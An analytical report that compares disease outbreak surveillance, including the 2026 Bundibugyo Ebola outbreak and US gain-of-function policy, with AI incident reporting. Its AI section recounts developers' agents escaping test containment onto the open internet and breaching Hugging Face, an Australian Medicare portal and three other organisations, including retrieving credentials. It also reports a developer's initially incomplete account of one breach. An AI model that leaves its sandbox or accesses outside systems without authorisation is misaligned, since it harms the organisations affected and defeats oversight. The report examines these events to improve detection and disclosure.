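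The provincial laboratory had already tested 20 samples and found no Ebola, but its standard test does not detect Bundibugyo virus. The disease was also hard to recognise from its symptoms, and some health workers had mistaken early cases for malaria and typhoid. The Italian magazine MOW's *Sta per scoppiare una pandemia di Ebola?* (2026) reports that samples collected as early as 28 April tested negative in the province and later positive in Kinshasa. If that date is right, health workers had collected samples containing the virus more than two weeks before a laboratory identified it.

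In May a WHO official told reporters that the virus had circulated for "a couple months" before it was diagnosed, according to Insurance Journal (2026). By August WHO had used genetic sequencing to move its estimate of the start back to February, the Associated Press reported in *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). Confirmed cases later doubled every 18 days. At that rate, infections would multiply about 32 times in three months, but the actual growth before the diagnosis is unknown.

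WHO's February statement had cited recent Ebola outbreaks as evidence of progress, because countries had contained them faster and with fewer deaths. Vaccines and rapid tests had helped greatly against the more common Ebola virus but were of little use against its rarer relative.

There may have been earlier signals in the region. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, describe four events that their surveillance programme, BEACON, picked up from media and official reports in March and April:

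| Date of report | Place | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | North Kivu, eastern Congo | One suspected Ebola case, with no published laboratory result |
| 10 March | Kasaï, central Congo | One death and several other people ill, with a negative Ebola test according to unofficial reports |
| 30 March | Burundi, near the Congolese border | 35 people ill and five dead, with negative tests for more than 200 pathogens |
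| 22 April | South Sudan | Three suspected cases, with negative initial tests |

Bhadelia and colleagues found no public explanation for any of the four events, though health officials may have had one they had not shared. The researchers do not claim that any of the events belonged to the epidemic, and Kasaï is a long way from Ituri. They point out that undiagnosed clusters are common in the region and usually stop growing. Nobody could declare an emergency over each one. But another test is far cheaper than an emergency declaration, so by the cost-loss rule even a small chance of a dangerous virus justifies sending a negative sample to a better laboratory.

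The Director-General declared a PHEIC two days after the laboratory identified the virus and 12 days after WHO's first alert, compared with 30 days for COVID-19. (WHO's first situation report, *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), dates the decision to 16 May. MOW says the decision came overnight, which probably explains the difference.) He acted so early that WHO was still following up with the two governments about their formal notifications.

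The amended rules explain the faster declaration only in part, if at all, because the earlier rules already let the Director-General act before the committee met. Ebola was also familiar, whereas the virus officials faced in January 2020 was new. The declaration shows that WHO can act on limited evidence, but not that it would act as fast on an unknown disease in a country that objected.

Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) described the early response as prompt but the undetected spread as a collective failure of global health security. It identified gaps in capacity and underfunded surveillance as the likely causes. In Congo, the largest identifiable delay came before there was a warning to act on, whereas in early 2020 most governments had weeks of public warning. Adding a new level of alarm does least to shorten the kind of delay seen in Congo.

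The two countries had markedly different results after the same declaration. Uganda had confirmed 19 cases by mid-June, 15 of them directly linked to Congo. It found no new cases after 16 July, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praised its rapid control of the virus. The committee found the outbreak's continuing growth in Congo to be of "grave concern". Uganda had the easier task because it was dealing mostly with a few imported cases. In Ituri, armed conflict kept investigators from reaching patients, and when the emergency began, health workers had listed only 65 contacts for 246 suspected cases. Several of those contacts died before anyone could isolate them.

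The virus later reached Kenya and Nigeria, though neither had reported new cases in the weeks before 17 November. WHO kept the PHEIC in place on 18 November and nine days later issued new recommendations calling for better security and faster research (WHO, 2026). Of the 720 deaths that officials in Congo had reported since 28 October, 452 occurred outside treatment centres. Six months after the alarm, health workers were still finding many patients too late to treat them or protect their families.

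## Whether AI has a working warning system

AI has no equivalent of the network of national offices through which governments report outbreaks to WHO. Governments get their warnings about AI mainly from tests that developers and a few public institutes run before a model's release, and from reports of incidents afterwards. Tests can reveal a danger before it hurts anybody, but they often fail to predict what happens in ordinary use, which incident reports show. In 2026, the incidents that most alarmed governments happened while companies were still training or testing their models, so most of the evidence was in the companies' records.

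### When a model outgrows its test

The research organisation METR tests AI models on tasks and estimates how long skilled people need for the same work. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and usually does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

The method works only if the model fails enough of the tasks in the set. METR states in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reached that limit in spring 2026. METR could put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, but could not reliably tell 20 hours from 100.

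This is a problem for if-then commitments. If a developer had promised extra safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, nobody could now show whether a model had reached it. Longer tasks would help, but writing them and timing specialists on them is slow when each task lasts a week. The test is therefore least informative about the most capable models, which governments most want to know about.

### Why a rising count can mislead

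Incident counts also don't show the level of risk. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from press coverage, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a count may rise because AI has become more dangerous, because people use it more, or because journalists cover it more. Reports also arrive late, so counts for recent months understate how many incidents occurred.

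Suppose a company expands its fleet of self-driving cars:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 5 million | 20 million |
| Incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Incidents per million miles | 2 | 1 |

Incidents have doubled from 10 to 20, but the risk per mile has halved. If a quarter of the second year's incidents have not yet reached the database, it will show only 15 for that year. An analyst who knows the usual delay can divide 15 by 0.75 to recover the true figure. Press attention can also distort the count. If journalists covered 40 per cent of incidents before a fatal crash and 80 per cent after it, the recorded number would double even if the actual number stayed the same.

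The raw count still matters for some purposes, because twice as many incidents may mean twice as many injured people, even if each mile has become safer. An accident that could kill thousands also becomes more likely overall if use grows faster than the accident rate falls.

### Six phases borrowed from epidemiology

During COVID-19, health agencies had to act on late and incomplete case counts. They sorted the epidemic into phases, such as acceleration and decline, and matched their measures to each. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for types of AI incident, including "endemic", which means persisting at a steady level.

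| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody has looked |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered incidents, at a very low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and effective controls are not yet in place |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a persistently high level |
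| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have reduced their rate and severity |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, and the controls work |

A regulator with few staff could just monitor rare types of incident and send its investigators to those that are expanding or endemic without controls. A type can also return to an earlier stage, for example when a safeguard stops working.

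To find the phase, Abraham and colleagues estimate how many recent incidents have yet to appear in the database. They divide the corrected count by a measure of use, such as miles driven. Where press attention distorts the figures, they estimate its effect from the popularity of related Google searches. They then check whether the adjusted figure is high or low compared with its past values, and whether it is rising. Their published rules overlap, since a low but rising figure fits both "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". This may help explain why no month in their main case study counted as "rare occurrence".

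### The check against California's records

That case study covers self-driving cars, because California keeps unusually good records of them. Companies testing them on public roads there must report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues could therefore check the press-based database against records that do not depend on journalists.

The study used 75 incidents from the database, covered in 565 reports between July 2014 and February 2025. The average reporting delay was 170 days, but the fitted delay model implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average.

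The two sets of records hardly matched. From January 2019, the database listed at most four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a statistically significant correlation.

The researchers also assigned phases to each series separately. The phases agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, while chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

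(15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.06

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so 0.06 is close to none. Some of the mismatch arises because the database includes crashes outside California and crashes involving cars with a human supervisor, and because journalists ignore many minor collisions that companies have to report. But a regulator relying on the press would have the same problem.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat while incidents per million miles driven fell, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

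### Why Abraham and colleagues want experts to declare a phase

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of specialists should declare the phase, using the model's output as one piece of evidence. Specialists know things the database does not contain, such as where a company has just started operating. To show how this might work, the researchers set aside incidents involving Teslas, which had human supervisors, and read the remaining reports for signs of new deployments. They picked out the arrival of the self-driving-car company Waymo in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Two of these events matched important changes in California's records.

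This supports expert panels much less than the failed match counts against the automatic method. The researchers made the judgement themselves, without convening a panel, and had California's records available when they did so. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that risk depends mainly on miles driven. A warning system based on that assumption could miss the kind of problem it should catch, such as a faulty software update.

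Their second case, fraud and other harm from deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), gives a better reason to involve people. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its tests, and regulators knew which company to contact. But anonymous users have copied deepfake software thousands of times, so nobody can recall it. The same statistical signal may therefore require quite different responses, and a model trained on incident counts has no data on which are possible.

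Statistical analysis dated a change in deepfake incidents to March 2022, a year before the raw count surged. But the analysis used data running to September 2025, and someone working in spring 2022 might not have seen the change.

Whoever makes such declarations will need to word them carefully. In 2026 the database's blog said that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported the claim as a study's finding.

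### The breaches of 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions with little supervision. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered the computer systems of outside organisations without their consent.

| | Hugging Face | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Three organisations in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
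| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time | Earliest in April |
| Developer discovers it | After 16 July | By 12 August | 24 July |
| Developer contacts those affected | About 20 July | 10 September | 27 July, with one organisation still unreached days later |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September | 30 July |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems* reports that OpenAI realised only afterwards that the agent was its own, citing people familiar with the investigation who spoke to Reuters. OpenAI said the account contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

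OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, one of the company's teams noticed that models under test had reached the open internet. In its August report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

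An outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since 13 May. He told Reuters that catching this at the time could have prevented the July attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers thought the activity went further than its report described.

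He may be right, but hindsight makes such signs look clearer than they were. Failing to act on the late-May signal is harder to excuse, because models had got out of a test that was meant to contain them. Staff could have seen that the test was no longer safe without predicting an attack on Hugging Face.

The disclosure in July prompted both companies to search their records. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. The company halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and found the three breaches the next day, in six of the runs. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed them before, according to *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (O'Neill and Ghaffary).

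Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500. Abraham and colleagues want rates like this, which press reports cannot supply. But the review may have missed some cases, and a low rate is less reassuring when a company runs very many tests. OpenAI's own search covered billions of training and test runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### A warning in the wrong inbox

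OpenAI's search found the Medicare case. An experimental model, which the company did not intend to release, gained access to non-public files on the portal while looking for figures on medical spending. Services Australia, which runs the portal, had not detected the intrusion. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the date of the breach in the United States.

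The email went to an inbox for public tips, which also attracted hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. Staff found the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the fault on 15 September. Information Age found from documents released to parliament that the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear of it for nine days. Australia's procedures therefore added to the delay, though by much less than OpenAI had.

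OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. In its email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), by the end of September it said that the model had retrieved some. It still reported no sign of access to anyone's medical records. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

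OpenAI listed activity affecting four Australian bodies, but the cases differed widely. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, OpenAI's agents apparently obtained only public material and failed to get past access controls. At Victoria's health department, it was unclear how much of what they retrieved should have been accessible. Depending on the definition, an analyst could count one breach or as many as four incidents. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by agreeing on a case definition before they count, but AI companies have no shared definition.

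On 16 September, OpenAI published a policy on reporting its models' misbehaviour. Tom's Hardware notes that cases affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying public disclosure makes sense because hackers could exploit a fault before its owner repairs it, but the same risk is a reason to tell the owner at once.

### How the delays compare with 24 hours

The IHR give countries 24 hours to notify the WHO after they assess an event. If OpenAI finished assessing the Medicare breach on 12 August, it took another 29 days to notify Services Australia. Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations it had identified. Under a similar rule, a company could argue that the 24 hours had not started because it was still assessing what had happened.

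Most of the delay came earlier. OpenAI took up to about 54 days to record the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took at least 85 days to discover its first breach. A duty to notify within 24 hours would not have shortened either delay, just as it could not have sped up the diagnosis of hantavirus on the MV Hondius.

AI developers have a great advantage over the ship's doctor because their computers can record what an agent did. Anthropic found its breaches within a day of halting its tests, though it acknowledged that it could have done more to review its logs beforehand. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff, but outsiders cannot easily confirm this. OpenAI also paused some of its training.

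The IHR also specify in advance whom to call, and they let WHO press a government about a rumour. Wiedermann-Moeller had no comparable power over OpenAI. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 connects two governments, so it would not have helped OpenAI find the right person at Services Australia.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents:

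| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | With the postponed high-risk rules, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025 |
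| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | The same developers, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
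| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | From January 2027 |

If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach and had started on 12 August, New York would have required a report by 15 August, the EU code by 17 August and California by 27 August. The last of these deadlines would have fallen two weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

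However, the breach might not have qualified. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The EU rules apply to models on the European market, so it is unclear whether they cover an experimental model that its developer never intends to release.

These rules also require companies to report to governments, with no general duty to tell the organisation whose systems an agent has entered, though privacy law may require that if personal data leaks. California keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, from 2027. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid. But Anthropic searched its own records because of OpenAI's public disclosure, and a confidential report to a Californian office would not have prompted that search.

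The deadlines also do not help if a company has not looked for incidents, because they start only when the company becomes aware of an incident or discovers it. They may not cover near misses at all. When OpenAI's team saw models on the open internet in May, nobody had yet been hurt, and the attack on Hugging Face was still weeks away.

Abraham and colleagues would extend the EU duty to all types of incident and protect companies that report near misses. They suggest deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Like the IHR, an AI rule could cover events that nobody has yet explained, including any unauthorised exit from a test environment. Most of these events would prove harmless, but reporting one takes little work compared with investigating a breach. Somebody would still have to read the reports, and regulators would need to know how many runs each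 company had carried out to tell whether the rate of such events was rising.

Australia's government ordered a rapid review of AI companies' duty to notify, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Legislation on AI safety may follow in 2027.

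## How much evidence it should take to stop risky biology

Reporting rules for AI are new, but American officials have argued since 2012 over what evidence should stop an experiment on a dangerous pathogen. They have acted mainly by deciding which research the government will fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no overarching federal law sets enforceable penalties for unsafe laboratory work. Apart from controls on certain listed agents, federal rules generally don't cover privately funded research.

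### From a list of 15 agents to a general suspension

The first rule came in March 2012, after the disclosure of the ferret experiments. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2012), it applied to a list of 15 agents and toxins and required a review of any work that would make one of them more lethal or transmissible. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that officials later checked a few hundred projects on these agents and found only a handful that needed special attention.

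In the summer of 2014, the CDC disclosed that dozens of its workers might have been exposed to live anthrax, and that one of its laboratories had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Staff also found forgotten vials of smallpox virus on the NIH campus. Nobody fell ill, but the accidents prompted the White House to pause funding that October for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. None of the accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they showed that even leading laboratories make mistakes, and the same mistake with an enhanced virus could be far worse.

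NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added a review step for grants of this kind, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported. Funders referred a project to a health department committee if they expected it to produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen. The committee reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years. Such research may have been rare, or funders may have referred too little of it.

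The narrow definition was probably one reason. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that a government advisory board wanted reviews to also cover pathogens with lower fatality rates, because COVID-19 had devastated the world even though it killed a small share of the people it infected.

Funders' judgement may have been another reason. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, describes in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* how NIH scientists considered a proposal from the Wuhan Institute of Virology in 2016, during the pause. By its account, they discussed concerns but relied on assumptions and let the work proceed without deeper checks. One case chosen by a critic is weak evidence of how the scientists usually behaved. Still, an agency that wants to fund a project has a reason not to send it to a stricter reviewer.

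In May 2024 the White House widened its rules for research on risky pathogens. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan that had altered bat viruses. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that research on extinct pathogens would receive the closest scrutiny, and that institutions taking any federal money for life sciences were told to oversee their privately funded work in a similar way. Marc Lipsitch, who had pressed for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, supported the policy in an essay with two colleagues, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024).

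The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to have it revised or replaced. According to the University of Maine's summary, NIH said in June that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* noted that researchers had 13 days to report any of their work that met the definition. The order allowed 120 days to write the new policy, but the White House took 441.

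### How the 2026 policy works

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July and came out on 28 July. It drops the list of pathogens and applies to any biological agent that can cause harm. The government will not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
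- disrupting immunity or making a vaccine less effective
- making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or reconstructing an extinct or eradicated agent

These outcomes cover a great deal of ordinary microbiology, which makes the second condition important. The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system, or heavy trade losses in farming.

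A "potential" category covers research that could produce one of the outcomes but does not meet the definition of dangerous research. A scientist who thinks a proposal may belong there must first analyse its risks and benefits with a review group at their institution. If an agency is considering funding the proposal, the scientist must also write a plan to keep the experiment from producing a prohibited result. An independent body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in urgent cases. It can also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists said their work raised no concern.

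Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A scientist may therefore use software to design a new biological agent, but must follow the policy before making it. There is a good reason for this line, since a computer file cannot infect anyone, but a design can be copied, and the government also counts dangerous information among the possible harms of research. For now, the White House has promised only that an interagency group will monitor work that combines biology and AI.

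If an experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a legal summary, adds that a wrong certification could lead to claims under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

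### The dispute over the new threshold

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), director Jay Bhattacharya welcomed the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. He also argued in the Wall Street Journal that funders would no longer assess their own projects. He is right that outside review improves on 2017, when funders decided which projects to refer for review. But the funding agencies set up the new body, government officials can sit on it, and it only makes recommendations to the agency, which still decides.

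The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, makes a more basic argument for a ban. In *The Fauci factor*, he says nobody weighed the risks of the bird flu experiments against their benefits before doing them. Supporters claimed the work would help the world stay ahead of the next pandemic, but virologists had never predicted a pandemic, and the next one came from a coronavirus.

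His complaint about the missing analysis is strong because it concerns what researchers owed the public before they started. The failed predictions are weaker evidence, because only one new pandemic has occurred since those experiments and supporters also hoped to learn about drug resistance and vaccines. Those benefits would still have to be large to justify even a small chance of starting a pandemic.

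Critics of the policy object mainly to its wording. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch said its implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that shutting down research in the policy's broadly defined categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

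The text supports Lipsitch's criticism. It bans research that has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome. The lower standard, for research with the potential for such an outcome, is that experts expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". The text gives no number for either phrase. If one university reads "substantial" as 5 per cent and another as 50 per cent, an experiment with a 20 per cent chance is forbidden at the first and open to review at the second. A footnote adds that benefits to medicine should be weighed against the harm, but doesn't explain whether a large benefit can exempt research that otherwise meets the definition of dangerous work.

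Gronvall also pointed out that researchers often do experiments because they cannot predict the results. This makes the penalty for failing to recognise an unexpected result especially worrying. A scientist who abandons a doubtful project loses that project, but one who continues and misjudges it could lose five years of funding. Many will avoid such work even if the review body would have approved it. Whether this happens on a large scale is not yet known, and the evidence does not establish Gronvall's claim that the government intends it.

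### The projects that stayed on hold

The best evidence so far about what is lost by stopping research comes from work that NIH stopped in 2025. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of Science's report, says that 40 projects would remain on hold under the new policy. About half involve tuberculosis, and others study the antibodies people make against deadly viruses without using the pathogens directly. NIH has since paused at least several more.

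Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so scientists do not normally expect a laboratory strain to start a dangerous epidemic. An experiment that made the bacterium resistant to antibiotics would increase that risk, so some of the pauses may have been reasonable. But tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so *C* in the cost-loss rule, the value of the research given up, may be large, while *L* is smaller than for a pandemic virus. Pausing the antibody projects is even harder to explain as a precaution against a dangerous new organism.

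A temporary suspension can be sensible while officials examine a project, but it does more harm the longer they take. The policy told agencies to issue guidance to research institutions within 120 days of 20 July, or by 17 November. Another passage gives agency heads 180 days, or until mid-January 2027. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed institutions as waiting for NIH's guidance, with the projects paused until it arrives.

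The ban also leaves a large gap, because a private donor could still pay for an experiment that the government considers too dangerous to fund. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must report dangerous work that others fund, but those without such money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require new legislation. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that a committee sent to the full Senate that September, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, but the board would mainly approve federal funding.

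### Mirror life

Mirror life is the only target of the 2026 policy that does not exist. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

Thirty-eight scientists published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in *Science* in December 2024. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of the natural ones. The viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check might not control it either. If it found enough to eat, it could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment, and nobody could remove it. The scientists thought that building one was at least a decade away. They wanted no one to try unless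 compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, which is the strong version of the precautionary principle.

虎嗅网 reports that some scientists consider a ban premature, and they have some good reasons. Biologists infer the danger from what they know about natural organisms, and nobody has shown that a mirror bacterium could find enough usable food in the wild. If construction is ten years off, waiting another year for better evidence adds little risk. A badly drafted ban could also prohibit work on mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make longer-lasting medicines. And it is hard to see how anyone could fully prove a mirror organism safe without making it.

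The case for restraint is still strong if the ban covers only making organisms. Few people's work depends on building one, so *C* is small, and it would probably rise once laboratories had invested money and careers in doing so. A government can also lift a funding ban if the theory turns out to be wrong. Studies of individual mirror molecules could meanwhile test parts of the argument. This case requires only that the possible loss be very large compared with what scientists would give up, without relying on Norman and colleagues' premise of eventual extinction.

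Scientists have since discussed the matter at conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. In June 2026 the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall wrote in the journal mSphere that, to the best of their knowledge, the consensus was that the risks of making mirror organisms far outweighed any benefits. They asked whether the research met an important need, whether suitable experts had weighed it and whether its risks could be reduced, and concluded that it failed this test. Wain-Hobson writes in *More tedium to call out* that the people behind the original warning organised the meetings, so biologists in general may agree less than those who attended.

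Wain-Hobson, who attended the Paris meeting, accuses the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall of inconsistency because they oppose mirror organisms but have defended gain-of-function research. In his view, the bird flu experiments fail the same test. One can consistently oppose mirror organisms and allow some virus research if the virus research has greater benefits and a smaller worst case. But Imperiale and Casadevall also argue that even the remotest chance of an escape matters when the danger is existential. Anyone who accepts that has to explain why a somewhat larger chance of a pandemic that kills millions should not also count heavily.

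The US government agreed with the warning. Its policy mentions mirror organisms only in footnotes, which add creating them to the first of the seven outcomes. This ends federal funding for that work, but no government has yet passed a law against creating mirror organisms.

### What set off each restriction

| Restriction | Trigger | What the trigger left uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Review rule of 2012 | Experiments with bird flu | How likely an escape or misuse was |
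| Funding pause of 2014 | Accidents at federal laboratories | Whether an enhanced virus would escape and spread |
| Policy of 2024, order of 2025 and most of the 2026 policy | Suspicion that research caused COVID-19 | Whether it did, and whether an enhanced virus was involved |
| Mirror-life clause of 2026 | A theoretical argument | Whether anyone could build the organism, and whether it would spread |

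To estimate the danger of an experiment, officials need to multiply several probabilities. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an experiment has a 10 per cent chance of producing a virus that spreads easily, the virus has a 1 per cent chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. The combined probability is 1 in 10,000, so if the pandemic would kill a million people, the expected loss is 100 lives. But if each probability could be three times higher or lower, the expected loss could be anywhere from about 4 lives to 2,700. A project expected to save 100 lives would look well worth doing if the expected loss were 4 lives, but indefensible if it were 2,700.

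Officials learned about only part of this calculation from each trigger. The bird flu experiments showed what scientists could make, and the accidents of 2014 were good evidence that pathogens escape from laboratories. The mirror-life argument is about how large the loss could be.

A laboratory origin for COVID-19 is unproven, but proof of one would be the most informative evidence of all, because it would show that research had already caused a pandemic. *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad*, in The Economist, reports that American intelligence officials have judged a natural origin more likely, though with low confidence. The CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin in January 2025, also with low confidence. A suspicion can still justify precautions when the possible loss is this large, but which precautions would help depends on how the outbreak began. If a researcher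 caught a natural virus from a stored sample, a ban on enhancing viruses would not have prevented the pandemic. Better safety checks might have, as might access to foreign laboratories' records. The Wuhan institute refused to cooperate with its American partner after the pandemic, so investigators could not retrieve records of NIH-funded work.

The documented accidents of 2014 led to a temporary pause covering three kinds of virus, while an unproven suspicion contributed to an open-ended ban covering every pathogen. The right rule also depends on the possible loss and the drawbacks of acting, so stronger evidence does not always require a stricter rule. But a ban with no end date needs a process for revising it when new evidence appears. The White House must review the 2026 policy at least every four years, yet it has not said what findings would lead it to allow any of the prohibited research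 again.

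## What happened when AI developers acted on risks they could not rule out

AI developers have also taken precautions against dangers that nobody had demonstrated. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with extra safeguards because it might help a novice make a biological weapon. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on another model because it might be able to attack well-protected computer systems. OpenAI confirmed in less than four weeks that this model had that ability, but whether the 2025 models could help a novice make a biological weapon remains unresolved.

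### How the standard works

The "cannot rule out" standard requires a safeguard unless the developer can show that its model has not crossed the threshold. This reverses the burden of proof in an ordinary if-then commitment, because once someone raises a serious doubt, anyone who wants to do without the safeguard has to resolve that doubt.

| What the tests show | Ordinary trigger | "Cannot rule out" standard | Proof of safety before release |
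|---|---|---|---|
| The model is clearly below the threshold | Release as usual | Release as usual | Release as usual |
| The result is unclear | Release as usual | Release with safeguards | No release |
| The model is clearly above the threshold | Release with safeguards | Release with safeguards | No release |

When a result is unclear, the developer adds safeguards instead of withholding the model, so it gives up much less. Under the cost-loss rule, a lower probability of harm is then enough to justify acting.

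Taken literally, the standard would cover every model, because no test can prove that a capability is completely absent. Developers therefore have to decide how much doubt warrants stricter protections. Anthropic made this decision in May 2025, when it applied them to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model introduced at the same time.

### The biological designations of 2025

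Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction.

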